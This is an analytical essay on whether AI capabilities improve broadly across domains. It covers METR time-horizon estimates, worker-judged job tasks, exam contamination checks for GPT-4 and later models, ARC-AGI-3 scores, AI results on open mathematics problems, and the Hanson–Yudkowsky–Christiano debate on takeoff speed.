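Another approach is to measure how quickly models improve in each domain. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's driving software.

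METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls with the length of the task. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ measures how strongly length affects success. A task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success. With $\beta = 0.6$, the average on METR's own software tasks, a model succeeds about 65% of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon and 35% of the time on tasks twice as long. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed this value of $\beta$ and found the horizon that would produce the score.

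| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest programming, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

The result for computer use shows that skills can improve at similar rates while remaining at very different levels. If horizons double every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap takes 21 to 27 months to close, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its creators. But models were also far behind on another benchmark where they could read the structure of web pages as text, so clicking may not explain the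 whole delay.

The rates described as "similar" vary widely. A time horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold, so domains at opposite ends of that range would quickly move apart. Driving improved even more slowly, by about 1.5 times a year, but Tesla's software is a separate system built for one task, so its slow progress is weak evidence about whether a general language model improves at everything together.

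METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. However, it could study only domains with suitable benchmarks, and tasks that are easy to run and score are also easier for models to improve on through reinforcement learning. The benchmarks included few of the main skills that managers or nurses use. Many of the figures for how long the tasks take humans were estimates, and for one mathematics benchmark they came from a single METR researcher who attempted some of the problems.

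These growth rates also don't establish the cause. Horizons could double at similar rates because the domains share abilities, or because developers put similar effort into each. Unlike the studies of general factors, METR's comparison doesn't test whether models ahead of the trend in one domain are usually ahead in others.

### Job tasks judged by workers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on job tasks rather than standard benchmarks. They drew more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of what people do at work and collected over 60,000 judgements of AI output from experienced workers. The main measure was whether the output was at least minimally sufficient to use without edits. For text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70%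 in the third quarter of 2025.

Mertens and colleagues used a regression to measure how success changes with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They contrast two patterns:

- In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply beyond a certain length. As models improve, the steep part of the curve moves towards longer tasks, and tasks that recently seemed out of reach become feasible within a short time.
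- In a "rising tide", the curve is fairly flat, so better models improve gradually on short and long tasks together.

The researchers found mostly rising tides. According to MIT Sloan, success fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer. METR usually finds a slope of 0.6, where a higher slope means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At that slope, a model that succeeded on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on only about 17% of tasks ten times longer. The MIT figures for job tasks imply a slope of about 0.08. METR leaves out benchmarks where most models have a slope below 0.25, because the time horizon is not a useful measure for them.

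The two results may differ because the length of a task matters most when each step depends on the previous ones. One mistake can make a long program fail, whereas a long report with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to use. Similarly, METR found that questions about hour-long videos were not much harder than questions about short ones.

A flat curve shows that gains are broad across task lengths, but they may not be broad across domains. Suppose a model completes 85% of bookkeeping tasks and 45% of engineering tasks, whatever their length. The curve would be flat in both fields, but the model would be much more useful to a bookkeeper than to an engineer. If only bookkeeping later improved, the average across both fields would still rise at every length.

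Mertens and colleagues also grouped the tasks into job families, and performance varied across them. *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the study, quotes the study's warning that near-perfect success may take years, "especially for tasks where current performance remains low". The post also notes that the job families left out humanities research, such as history and literary analysis. Comparing how fast the strongest and weakest families improved would be better evidence about shared progress than the slope for task length.

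The selection of tasks also limits the result. Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that a language model could address, so a nurse's written summary might qualify but moving a patient would not. This is sensible for studying language models, but it leaves out many of the tasks where progress would be most likely to lag.

Within that selection, the study is evidence that the gains extended beyond published tests. Laboratories are unlikely to have trained models on thousands of these exact tasks, and workers, rather than an automatic check, judged the output. But people have written a great deal about office work, and laboratories have paid professionals to produce training material for it. All three explanations therefore predict some improvement on these tasks.

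## Whether human exams are familiar material for models trained on web text

Exam scores are the best-known evidence that language models reached human level in many skills at about the same time. But a model trained on much of the public web has been trained on many exam questions, sample answers and revision guides. Critics therefore call exams "in distribution" for such models, meaning that exams are similar enough to the training data that familiarity could explain success. Exams can be familiar in several ways, some of which weaken a high score as evidence much more than others.

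### Four kinds of familiarity

The bar exam, which most Americans must pass to practise law, includes 200 multiple-choice questions. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, reproduce a published sample about a driver who sues a railroad after a train hits his car. A neighbour who didn't see the accident offers to testify that trains always sound their whistle at that crossing. The candidate has to choose among four statements about whether the court may hear her. (It may, because her testimony is evidence of a routine practice.) Training text could prepare a model for this question in four ways:

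| What the training text contained | Example | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | The railroad question with its answer | Possibly only recall |
| A near copy | A question about whether a bus driver always sounds the horn | At least an ability to match a new case to a known one |
| The same format | Thousands of four-option questions on other subjects | Knowledge of the law, plus practice at taking such tests |
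| The same subject | A textbook chapter on evidence of routine practice | An ability to apply a rule to new facts |

Human candidates also study the subject and practise the format, often for months, so a model's familiarity with either doesn't make its score illegitimate. Format practice does distort comparisons, because a model can gain points from it without learning any law. Having seen the same question is much more damaging, because the score may then be no guide to how the model would do on new questions. Having seen a near copy falls between the two, and the closer the copy, the less reasoning the model needs.

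### How OpenAI checked GPT-4's exams

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5 a practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice section that it was unlikely to have learned from. The model got 50.3% right, while the average student gets 68%. Three months later, GPT-4 passed the student average. It also reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, but only the 54th on the writing section.

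OpenAI checked GPT-4's exams for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, as follows:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text.
2. Pick three random strings of 50 characters from each question, or use the whole question if it is shorter.
3. Flag the question if any of those strings appears in the training text.
4. Estimate the score again without the flagged questions, and report the lower of the two scores.

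If GPT-4 had mostly been recalling answers, it should have done better on the flagged questions. On several exams it did worse:

| Exam | Questions | Share flagged | Score on unflagged questions | Score on flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 19% | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 39% | 83.6% | 64.1% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 35% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
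| GRE Verbal | 40 | 25% | 96.7% | 100% |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 55 | 82% | 60.0% | 75.6% |

For the version of GPT-4 without image input, leaving out the flagged LSAT questions raised the estimated score from 161 to 167, or from about the 83rd percentile to the 95th. The flagged questions may have been harder. Chance could also explain part of the gap, which is about two standard errors with 100 questions. The medical exam has far more questions and shows almost no difference.

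OpenAI compared only the questions and their context, so the model may not have seen the answer to a flagged question. An English literature exam prints passages from published works, so a match may only mean that the book was in GPT-4's training data. The check also left too few unflagged questions on some exams to be useful, with only ten in the literature section and none in the GRE writing test.

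A more worrying error is that the check can miss questions that were in the training data. Each sampled string is 50 characters long, not counting spaces, or about ten words, and the check misses a question if every sampled string differs from the training text by even one letter. Suppose a website had rewritten the railroad question so that a woman sues a rail company after a train strikes her van. The legal problem and the answer would be the same, but no 50-character string would match. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences can hide a match. Random sampling can also miss text that was copied exactly. If a third of a question's text appeared word for word in the training data, three random strings would all miss it about 30% of the time.

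The check flagged nothing in the bar exam, so GPT-4 probably wasn't trained on many of the questions word for word. This is only weak evidence about near copies. OpenAI also didn't check the data it used for later training on human preferences, although it considered contamination there unlikely because that data set was much smaller.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews other ways test material can influence training. A data set derived from a benchmark can contain the benchmark's content in different words. Developers can also test many versions of a model on the same questions and keep the one that scores best, which fits the model to the test even if the questions never enter the training data.

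Newer checks look for more than identical strings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Checking those five million or so pairs is manageable, but comparing every test item by meaning with trillions of tokens of pretraining text would be far harder. Outsiders usually can't even check for identical strings. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that nobody else has access to the training data.

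### Whom GPT-4 beat on the bar exam

Even without contamination, a percentile depends on who else took the exam and how the examiners marked it. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepts for the sake of argument that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 (158 for multiple choice and 140 for essays). OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile but cited no source for the figure, and the exam's organisers publish no official percentiles.

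The figure matches a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than first-time candidates. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. Martínez estimated GPT-4's rank in several groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
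|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July figures come from the Illinois charts. For first-timers, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, twice the published average for the multiple-choice section. The spread came from New York's pass rate. If $x$ is the passing score, $\mu$ the mean and $z$ the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share who failed, the standard deviation is

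$$\sigma = \frac{x-\mu}{z}.$$

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among those who passed, but the results put it at the 45th. The lower figure is consistent with the other results. About 62% of first-timers scored below GPT-4 and 31% scored below 270, the most common passing score, so GPT-4 outscored $(62-31)/(100-31)$, or 45%, of those who passed.

The essay score is doubtful. Official graders use a detailed guide for each question and train by marking 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no such guide or training, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They compared its answers with good answers published by Maryland, and the scores of those answers are unknown. They did send unlabelled samples to other lawyers, who gave scores at least as high. But small errors matter, because GPT-4's essay rank among first-time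 test-takers would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th if its essays deserved nine points fewer.

In 50 new trials, Martínez found that GPT-4 answered an average of 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost the same as the original 75.7%. GPT-4 passed by 28 points, so only a very large error in the essay marks would mean it had failed. Among first-time test-takers, GPT-3.5 ranked at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd, which is still a large improvement for one generation of models. The correction changes when AI reached the level of a good law graduate more than it changes how fast AI progressed.

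### Programming problems before and after the cutoff

A better test for recall is to compare a model's performance on problems published before and after its training data ends. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, describe such a comparison for GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. The model solved most Codeforces problems from before this date but failed on newer ones. They conclude that it had memorised solutions, or at least enough of them to fill in the rest.

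A gradual rise in problem difficulty wouldn't produce a sudden drop at the cutoff. Learning from online explanations of older problems, which may be more plentiful, is close to memorising those problems. Memorisation didn't inflate OpenAI's published Codeforces rating for GPT-4, because the company had used recent contests. That rating was very low, and the model solved no problems in about half of the simulated contests.

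Kapoor and colleagues point out that a drop at the cutoff strongly suggests contamination, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. Developers may have added newer questions in later training, for instance because users had typed them into ChatGPT.

Recall explains much of GPT-4's apparent skill at contest programming in 2023. But OpenAI's later systems did well on contests held after their training data ended, including the AtCoder finals of July 2026, so recall can't explain the 2026 results.

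### Asking for the same knowledge in another form

Altering a known problem also separates recall from skill. Razeghi and colleagues found that changing the numbers in a multiplication was enough to make GPT-J much less accurate. Changing a question's format while keeping the facts the same shows how much of a score depends on format.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) follows the same facts through a model's training. The model could complete sentences about them after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000, answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and answer negated multiple-choice questions after 868,000. Even after it could handle a format, it sometimes couldn't use a fact in that format that it already used in another. A wrong answer may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format more than missing knowledge.

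A model can learn an exam's format quickly. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on 20 practice bar exam questions from each of seven areas of law. Its average accuracy on a separate exam rose from 36% to 53%, and the share of answers that their software couldn't read fell from 30% to under 5%.

If unreadable answers counted as wrong, the model was right on about 51% of its readable answers before the practice and 53–55% afterwards, so nearly all of the improvement would have come from answering in the expected form. The best combination of instructions and settings also improved little, from 62% to 67%. However, even after practice the model's average was far below GPT-4's 76%, so familiarity with the format alone doesn't explain GPT-4's score.

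### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of format practice across 56 openly released models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, the 57-subject exam MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. They fitted the scores with

$$A = \alpha\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

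where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point where models begin to beat guessing and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then trained every model on the same practice material and tested it again. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which lost their advantage. Training only some of the older models on this material produced a gap of similar size between them and the other older models.

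Further tests make it unlikely that newer models did better because they had memorised the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored without listing the options, by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method, but they did much better than older ones when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with four lettered options. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared. The tests showed that newer models were better at multiple choice, but didn't clearly show that they knew more.

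The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the practice material held about 200 million tokens of mathematics, enough to teach the models new methods as well as a format. Two students may get the same mark after taking the same course even if one knew much more at the start. Equal scores after practice therefore don't prove that the original 19-point gap was superficial.

Practice also changed how suddenly models appeared to improve. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about $10^{22}$ pretraining operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about $6 \times 10^{20}$, around a seventeenth as much. The logarithm of pretraining computation explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before practice and 95% after it. Smaller models evidently had some knowledge that they couldn't yet show on a multiple-choice test.

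These results weaken claims about progress between models of similar size, but they support a large role for pretraining, because pretraining compute predicted scores very well once every model had trained on practice material. The method is limited because many tasks lack good practice material, and the study included none of the leading closed models.

### Exams taken when they were new

A model can't have memorised the questions in a newly written exam unless someone leaked them. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts. The models followed the same rules as the human candidates, all of whom had to be qualified lawyers with at least five years of relevant experience. The exam had 50 questions with three options each, followed by a written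 judgment on a case, with a limit of two hours.

GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik got satisfactory results on the knowledge test, but all three failed the written judgment, citing legal provisions incorrectly and arguing poorly. Some versions of the system could search a library of legal documents, so a lack of legal knowledge was probably not the only problem.

The same system had looked good on five earlier exams. The researchers had tuned it on these exams, which could have made the results too optimistic, and the models may also have seen some of the old questions. Marking is another reason, because when Karp and colleagues used language models as markers, the models' assessments often differed from the official committee's.

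In Brazil, models also passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did badly at drafting a legal petition. On the American bar exam, GPT-4 ranked much higher in multiple choice than in essays. The models that took the Polish exam are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so their failure is poor evidence about what AI can do now, but it shows that in 2025 a good score on a knowledge test didn't guarantee that a model could write a passable judgment.

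Mathematics and programming olympiads give stronger evidence of how models perform on new questions. Models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and got full marks in 2026. Its problems require written proofs, so the models couldn't pick from listed answers. However, olympiad problems draw on a limited set of subjects and techniques, and old problems with full solutions are easy to find. A new problem may therefore resemble an old one, although human contestants also train on those old problems.

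Kapoor and colleagues describe memorisation as a spectrum, in which a model that hasn't seen a question has probably seen a similar one and may need only shallow reasoning to answer it. That is a reasonable worry about the bar exam, because textbooks cover similar cases many times. It is less convincing for the two AtCoder problems that none of the twelve human finalists solved, since the finalists had presumably also practised on many earlier problems.

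### Games without instructions

Chollet and colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation have tried to build tests on which prior knowledge helps little. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a series of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided similarities to existing video games.

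The Foundation also checked that the games differ from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. People can solve every game, but as of March 2026 leading models scored under 1%.

A score depends on efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026) explains the calculation. In a game with $L$ levels, level $l$ has a weight of $w_l = 2l/(L(L+1))$, so later levels count for more and all the weights add up to 1. A player who gets through $k$ levels receives

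$$S = \min\left(w_1+\dots+w_k,\; w_1e_1+\dots+w_ke_k\right), \qquad e_l = \min\!\left(1.15,\,(h_l/a_l)^2\right),$$

where $h_l$ is the number of actions in the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the number the model used. In a six-level game, a model that completes only the first level with human efficiency scores 4.8%. One that completes all six with twice as many actions as people need scores 25%.

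In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize verified the 100% result. A full score means that the model completed every level and was about as efficient as the human baseline, or better. A score of 70.3% could mean that it completed every level using about 19% more actions than people, or that it failed some levels. The 30-point difference between the setups again shows that a score depends on how the test presents its task.

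A model can't have memorised solutions to games that the Foundation keeps secret, but it may have practised on similar ones, since 25 of the games are public. The Foundation believes this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which use grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions. The private puzzles are then nearly the same as ones the model has trained on.

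As evidence, the ARC Prize Foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, but in its reasoning it still converted the numbers into the colours ARC-AGI uses. This suggests its training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material, and makes high scores on the older tests weaker evidence of learning something new.

The Foundation says that private tests should differ substantially from the public examples to prevent a repeat. ARC-AGI-3 games still give a clear signal when a player completes a level, so laboratories could use similar games for reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know how much laboratories did this between March and November. The November result rules out recall of particular games, but it doesn't show how much the model learned from practice on similar ones.

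### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved mathematical problem has no known answer for a model to memorise. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by djbinder on LessWrong (2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians solved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four.

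Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So most of these successes didn't come from searching for counterexamples, which might require less insight than a proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. This figure is more useful than a list of the model's best results because the 4,000 problems were not limited to ones it could solve.

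The most discussed problems in mathematics are very unlikely to have a solution in an overlooked paper, as an obscure problem might, because many experts have followed them for decades. The models' training data covered the subject extensively, including partial results and proofs of related theorems, but human mathematicians had read the same papers without solving the problems. By 2026, at least in mathematics, leading models could produce results that weren't in their training data.

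A later model's ability to prove new theorems doesn't show that earlier models got their exam scores by working out the answers. GPT-4 could recall old programming solutions in 2023. A model can also rely on memory for one question and work out the next.

### What exams leave out

A new exam can rule out recall and still be a poor measure of professional work. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Language models are strongest at subject knowledge, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that the bar exam puts too much weight on it and too little on practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard way.

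An exam can be a rough guide to how well a person would do a job because people who have the skills it tests usually have other skills the job requires. Someone who has finished law school and can apply the rules of evidence can probably also interview a client, notice that a document is missing and ask a colleague for help, so the exam doesn't need to test those abilities separately. A language model may have learned the rules without any of the other skills, so the same score can predict much less about how well it would do the job.

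The comparison is also unequal in other ways. Martínez notes that a person takes the bar exam without books, while a model has been trained on a vast amount of legal text. The exam also covers general principles rather than any state's specific law. Most lawyers need only to pass, so they have little reason to aim for a higher score, and a model's rank above the passing mark therefore means less.

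Mathematics is different because proving open conjectures is part of a mathematician's work, so a solved conjecture is direct evidence of professional ability, though only of one part of the profession. A legal filing has no single correct answer to check against, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in designing the tests and studying how they use AI in their daily work.

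## What the fast and continuous views of takeoff make of broad gains

Long before one model could write programs and pass law exams, people disagreed about whether AI would surpass human ability gradually or suddenly. The best-known arguments come from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. They also disagreed about how general such an AI would be and whether one project could get far ahead of the others. Broad gains are much more relevant to some of these questions than to others.

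### Hanson: many tools and many small improvements

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two had argued about this since 2008. ("Foom" means an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its tools, uses them to make even better ones, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. Investors would doubt this plan, and Hanson asked why the same story should be more believable about an AI.

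Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

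In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. He expects progress to come mostly in small steps because other innovation does. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepts that AlphaGo was a large step but doesn't consider it unusual in the history of computing.

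The size of the steps affects how much warning people get. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%. If it depends on thousands of small steps and researchers have taken only half of them, the chance is far lower. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too long.

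Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very fast. He thought it would probably begin with software copies of human brains. He also thought the leading project would be no more than about a year ahead, because shared standards and leaked information would help the others catch up.

### Yudkowsky: a few insights and a threshold

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools affected too little of the work. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by only 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the same change improves the team by 25%. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would improve the part that matters most. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and that perhaps only one or two were important.

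When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) took up the question again, Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains share nearly all of the human brain's design, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet they also let people build nuclear plants. On this argument, a fairly small change in design can bring a large gain across many skills at once.

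He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where each fission triggers, on average, some number of further fissions. If that number is 0.999, a chain that starts with a million fissions will shrink to about 45 after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it will grow to about 22 billion. An AI just below the equivalent threshold could look unimpressive a short time before an AI just above it became unstoppable.

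The fast view of takeoff is compatible with gradual progress at first. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the debate book, Yudkowsky allowed that researchers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, though he thought this less likely than a rapid rise. But his analysis seemed to rule out smooth improvement continuing after researchers had pushed an AI past the level of very smart people.

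### Christiano: continuous progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. Developers invest in whatever works, so they make the easy improvements early and leave few large jumps for later. In the 2021 conversation he attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering a field where progress had depended on individual programmers. He expected no such jump in a field where companies were already spending heavily.

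Christiano proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It is fast if output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling. To double in four years, output must grow about 19% a year. Christiano put current growth at 3–4% a year, a rate at which output doubles in roughly 18 to 23 years.

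"Slow" is therefore a relative term. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only two years in total.

A simple equation shows what "continuous" means here. Suppose that the quality of AI, $Q$, improves at the rate

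$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = h + rQ,$$

where $h$ is the progress people make and $rQ$ is the progress AI adds. At first people do nearly all the work and $Q$ rises in almost a straight line. Later AI does most of it and growth becomes exponential. AI's contribution overtakes the human one when $rQ = h$, and at that moment total progress is only twice as fast as it would be with people alone.

Christiano agreed that his claim holds in a model like this, although he expected growth to accelerate even more than the equation implies. AI could overtake people at a hundred times their speed only if something kept its contribution close to zero until just before it overtook them. Yudkowsky's threshold could do this, so the two disagreed mainly about whether such a threshold exists.

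### Problems with the output test

The four-year test can give a misleading answer even when AI improves smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on the economy until it was nearly able to transform it. A reply in its discussion defends the test with an example in which AI can fully substitute for people and its output triples every year. The first year in which total output doubles is the one that begins with AI producing as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI has grown from almost nothing to half of all output, which by itself nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow.

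The answer changes if AI output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people do. By that point, total output has risen only 12.5% over the previous four years, apart from ordinary growth, so takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew smoothly.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) rejects world output as a measure of takeoff. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares rapid but continuous progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the height changes continuously but the descent is still terrifying. In Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

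### One model with many skills

Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson had expected developers to train many separate systems for particular domains. He added that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued was possible.

But in 2021 he also called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow". On this account, the model did well on many kinds of problem because it had learned a huge number of simple patterns from a huge amount of text, though it was not as deeply general as a chimpanzee. These two readings fit together poorly, because if the amount of data explains the breadth, then breadth is weak evidence that general ability depends on a few insights.

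Hanson's defenders give the data more weight. During the debate he had argued that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that much of a system's ability comes from what it knows. Yudkowsky had estimated that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. Training language models has since taken vast amounts of computation and a large share of what people have written. This counts less against Yudkowsky's estimate than it seems to, because he was estimating the computation needed to run a finished mind, which is far less than the amount needed to train one.

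Hanson was also wrong about how machines would acquire knowledge. He thought highly of Cyc, a project in which people entered facts and logical rules by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Language models instead learned from ordinary text, using one training method for every subject.

The evidence from inside models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A simple procedure produced systems with many skills, which favours Yudkowsky. But the separate units in Michaud and colleagues' theory, and the specialised procedures that Ruis and colleagues found, resemble Hanson's collection of tools, except that a single network contains them all.

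The transformer may be the kind of large single innovation that Hanson said could change his mind. If effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the transformer's 26-fold advantage over the older LSTM design equals about 14 months of progress, and perhaps more in the largest models.

In a continuation of the 2021 exchange, Christiano said that he didn't think GPT-3 lacked a "core of generality" and that he expected such models to "gracefully glide up" to human level. Yudkowsky had remarked that many abilities seemed to "simultaneously click" between GPT-2 and GPT-3, while Christiano thought that most such jumps came from how people measured them. The later record mostly supports Christiano's view that no core of generality was missing, since pretrained transformers went on to win contests in programming and mathematics. But they also needed reinforcement learning on checkable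 tasks, so pretraining larger models was not enough by itself.

### Who predicted better

Several people have gone back over the debate to see whose predictions came true. In one review from 2023, the clearest cases were these:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, brain emulation or other AI? | Emulation, by a small margin | Other AI | Yudkowsky, weakly |
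| Can AI projects easily use one another's improvements? | Yes, as designs converge | No, designs differ too much | Hanson |
| Does progress depend heavily on computation? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |

The reviewer judged that Hanson had done slightly better overall. Other readers disagreed, some of them about individual verdicts. Developers share designs and methods, but they can't easily take a fact that one language model has learned and insert it into another, and they usually train new models from scratch.

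The reviewer also looked for an early statement of a prediction Yudkowsky later said he had made, that simple architectures would generalise across many domains. In the debate, he claimed that human-level AI would work across domains, but that claim was not about how simple its design would be. Hindsight makes vague predictions look more precise than they were, so the score is less useful than the individual cases.

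Christiano's picture of the industry has held up well so far. In 2021 he estimated annual spending on AI research and development at around $10 billion and expected investment to reach trillions of dollars before AI became extremely powerful. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Annual capital spending on AI is now approaching a trillion dollars, though this figure includes data centres as well as research. Huge investment in a visible technology fits Christiano's account better than one in which an obscure group makes the breakthrough, but it doesn't rule out such a breakthrough later.

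### Yudkowsky's guess about translation

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky also guessed that GPT-3 already understood language well enough to translate between Chinese and English faithfully and sound like a native speaker. He thought developers lacked a way to train the model to show that understanding. He expected about 170 billion parameters to be enough, possibly with no important change in architecture, but gave no date.

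Language models have overtaken professional reference translations, which supports the central part of the guess. That result covers several language pairs, though, so it doesn't directly test translation between Chinese and English.

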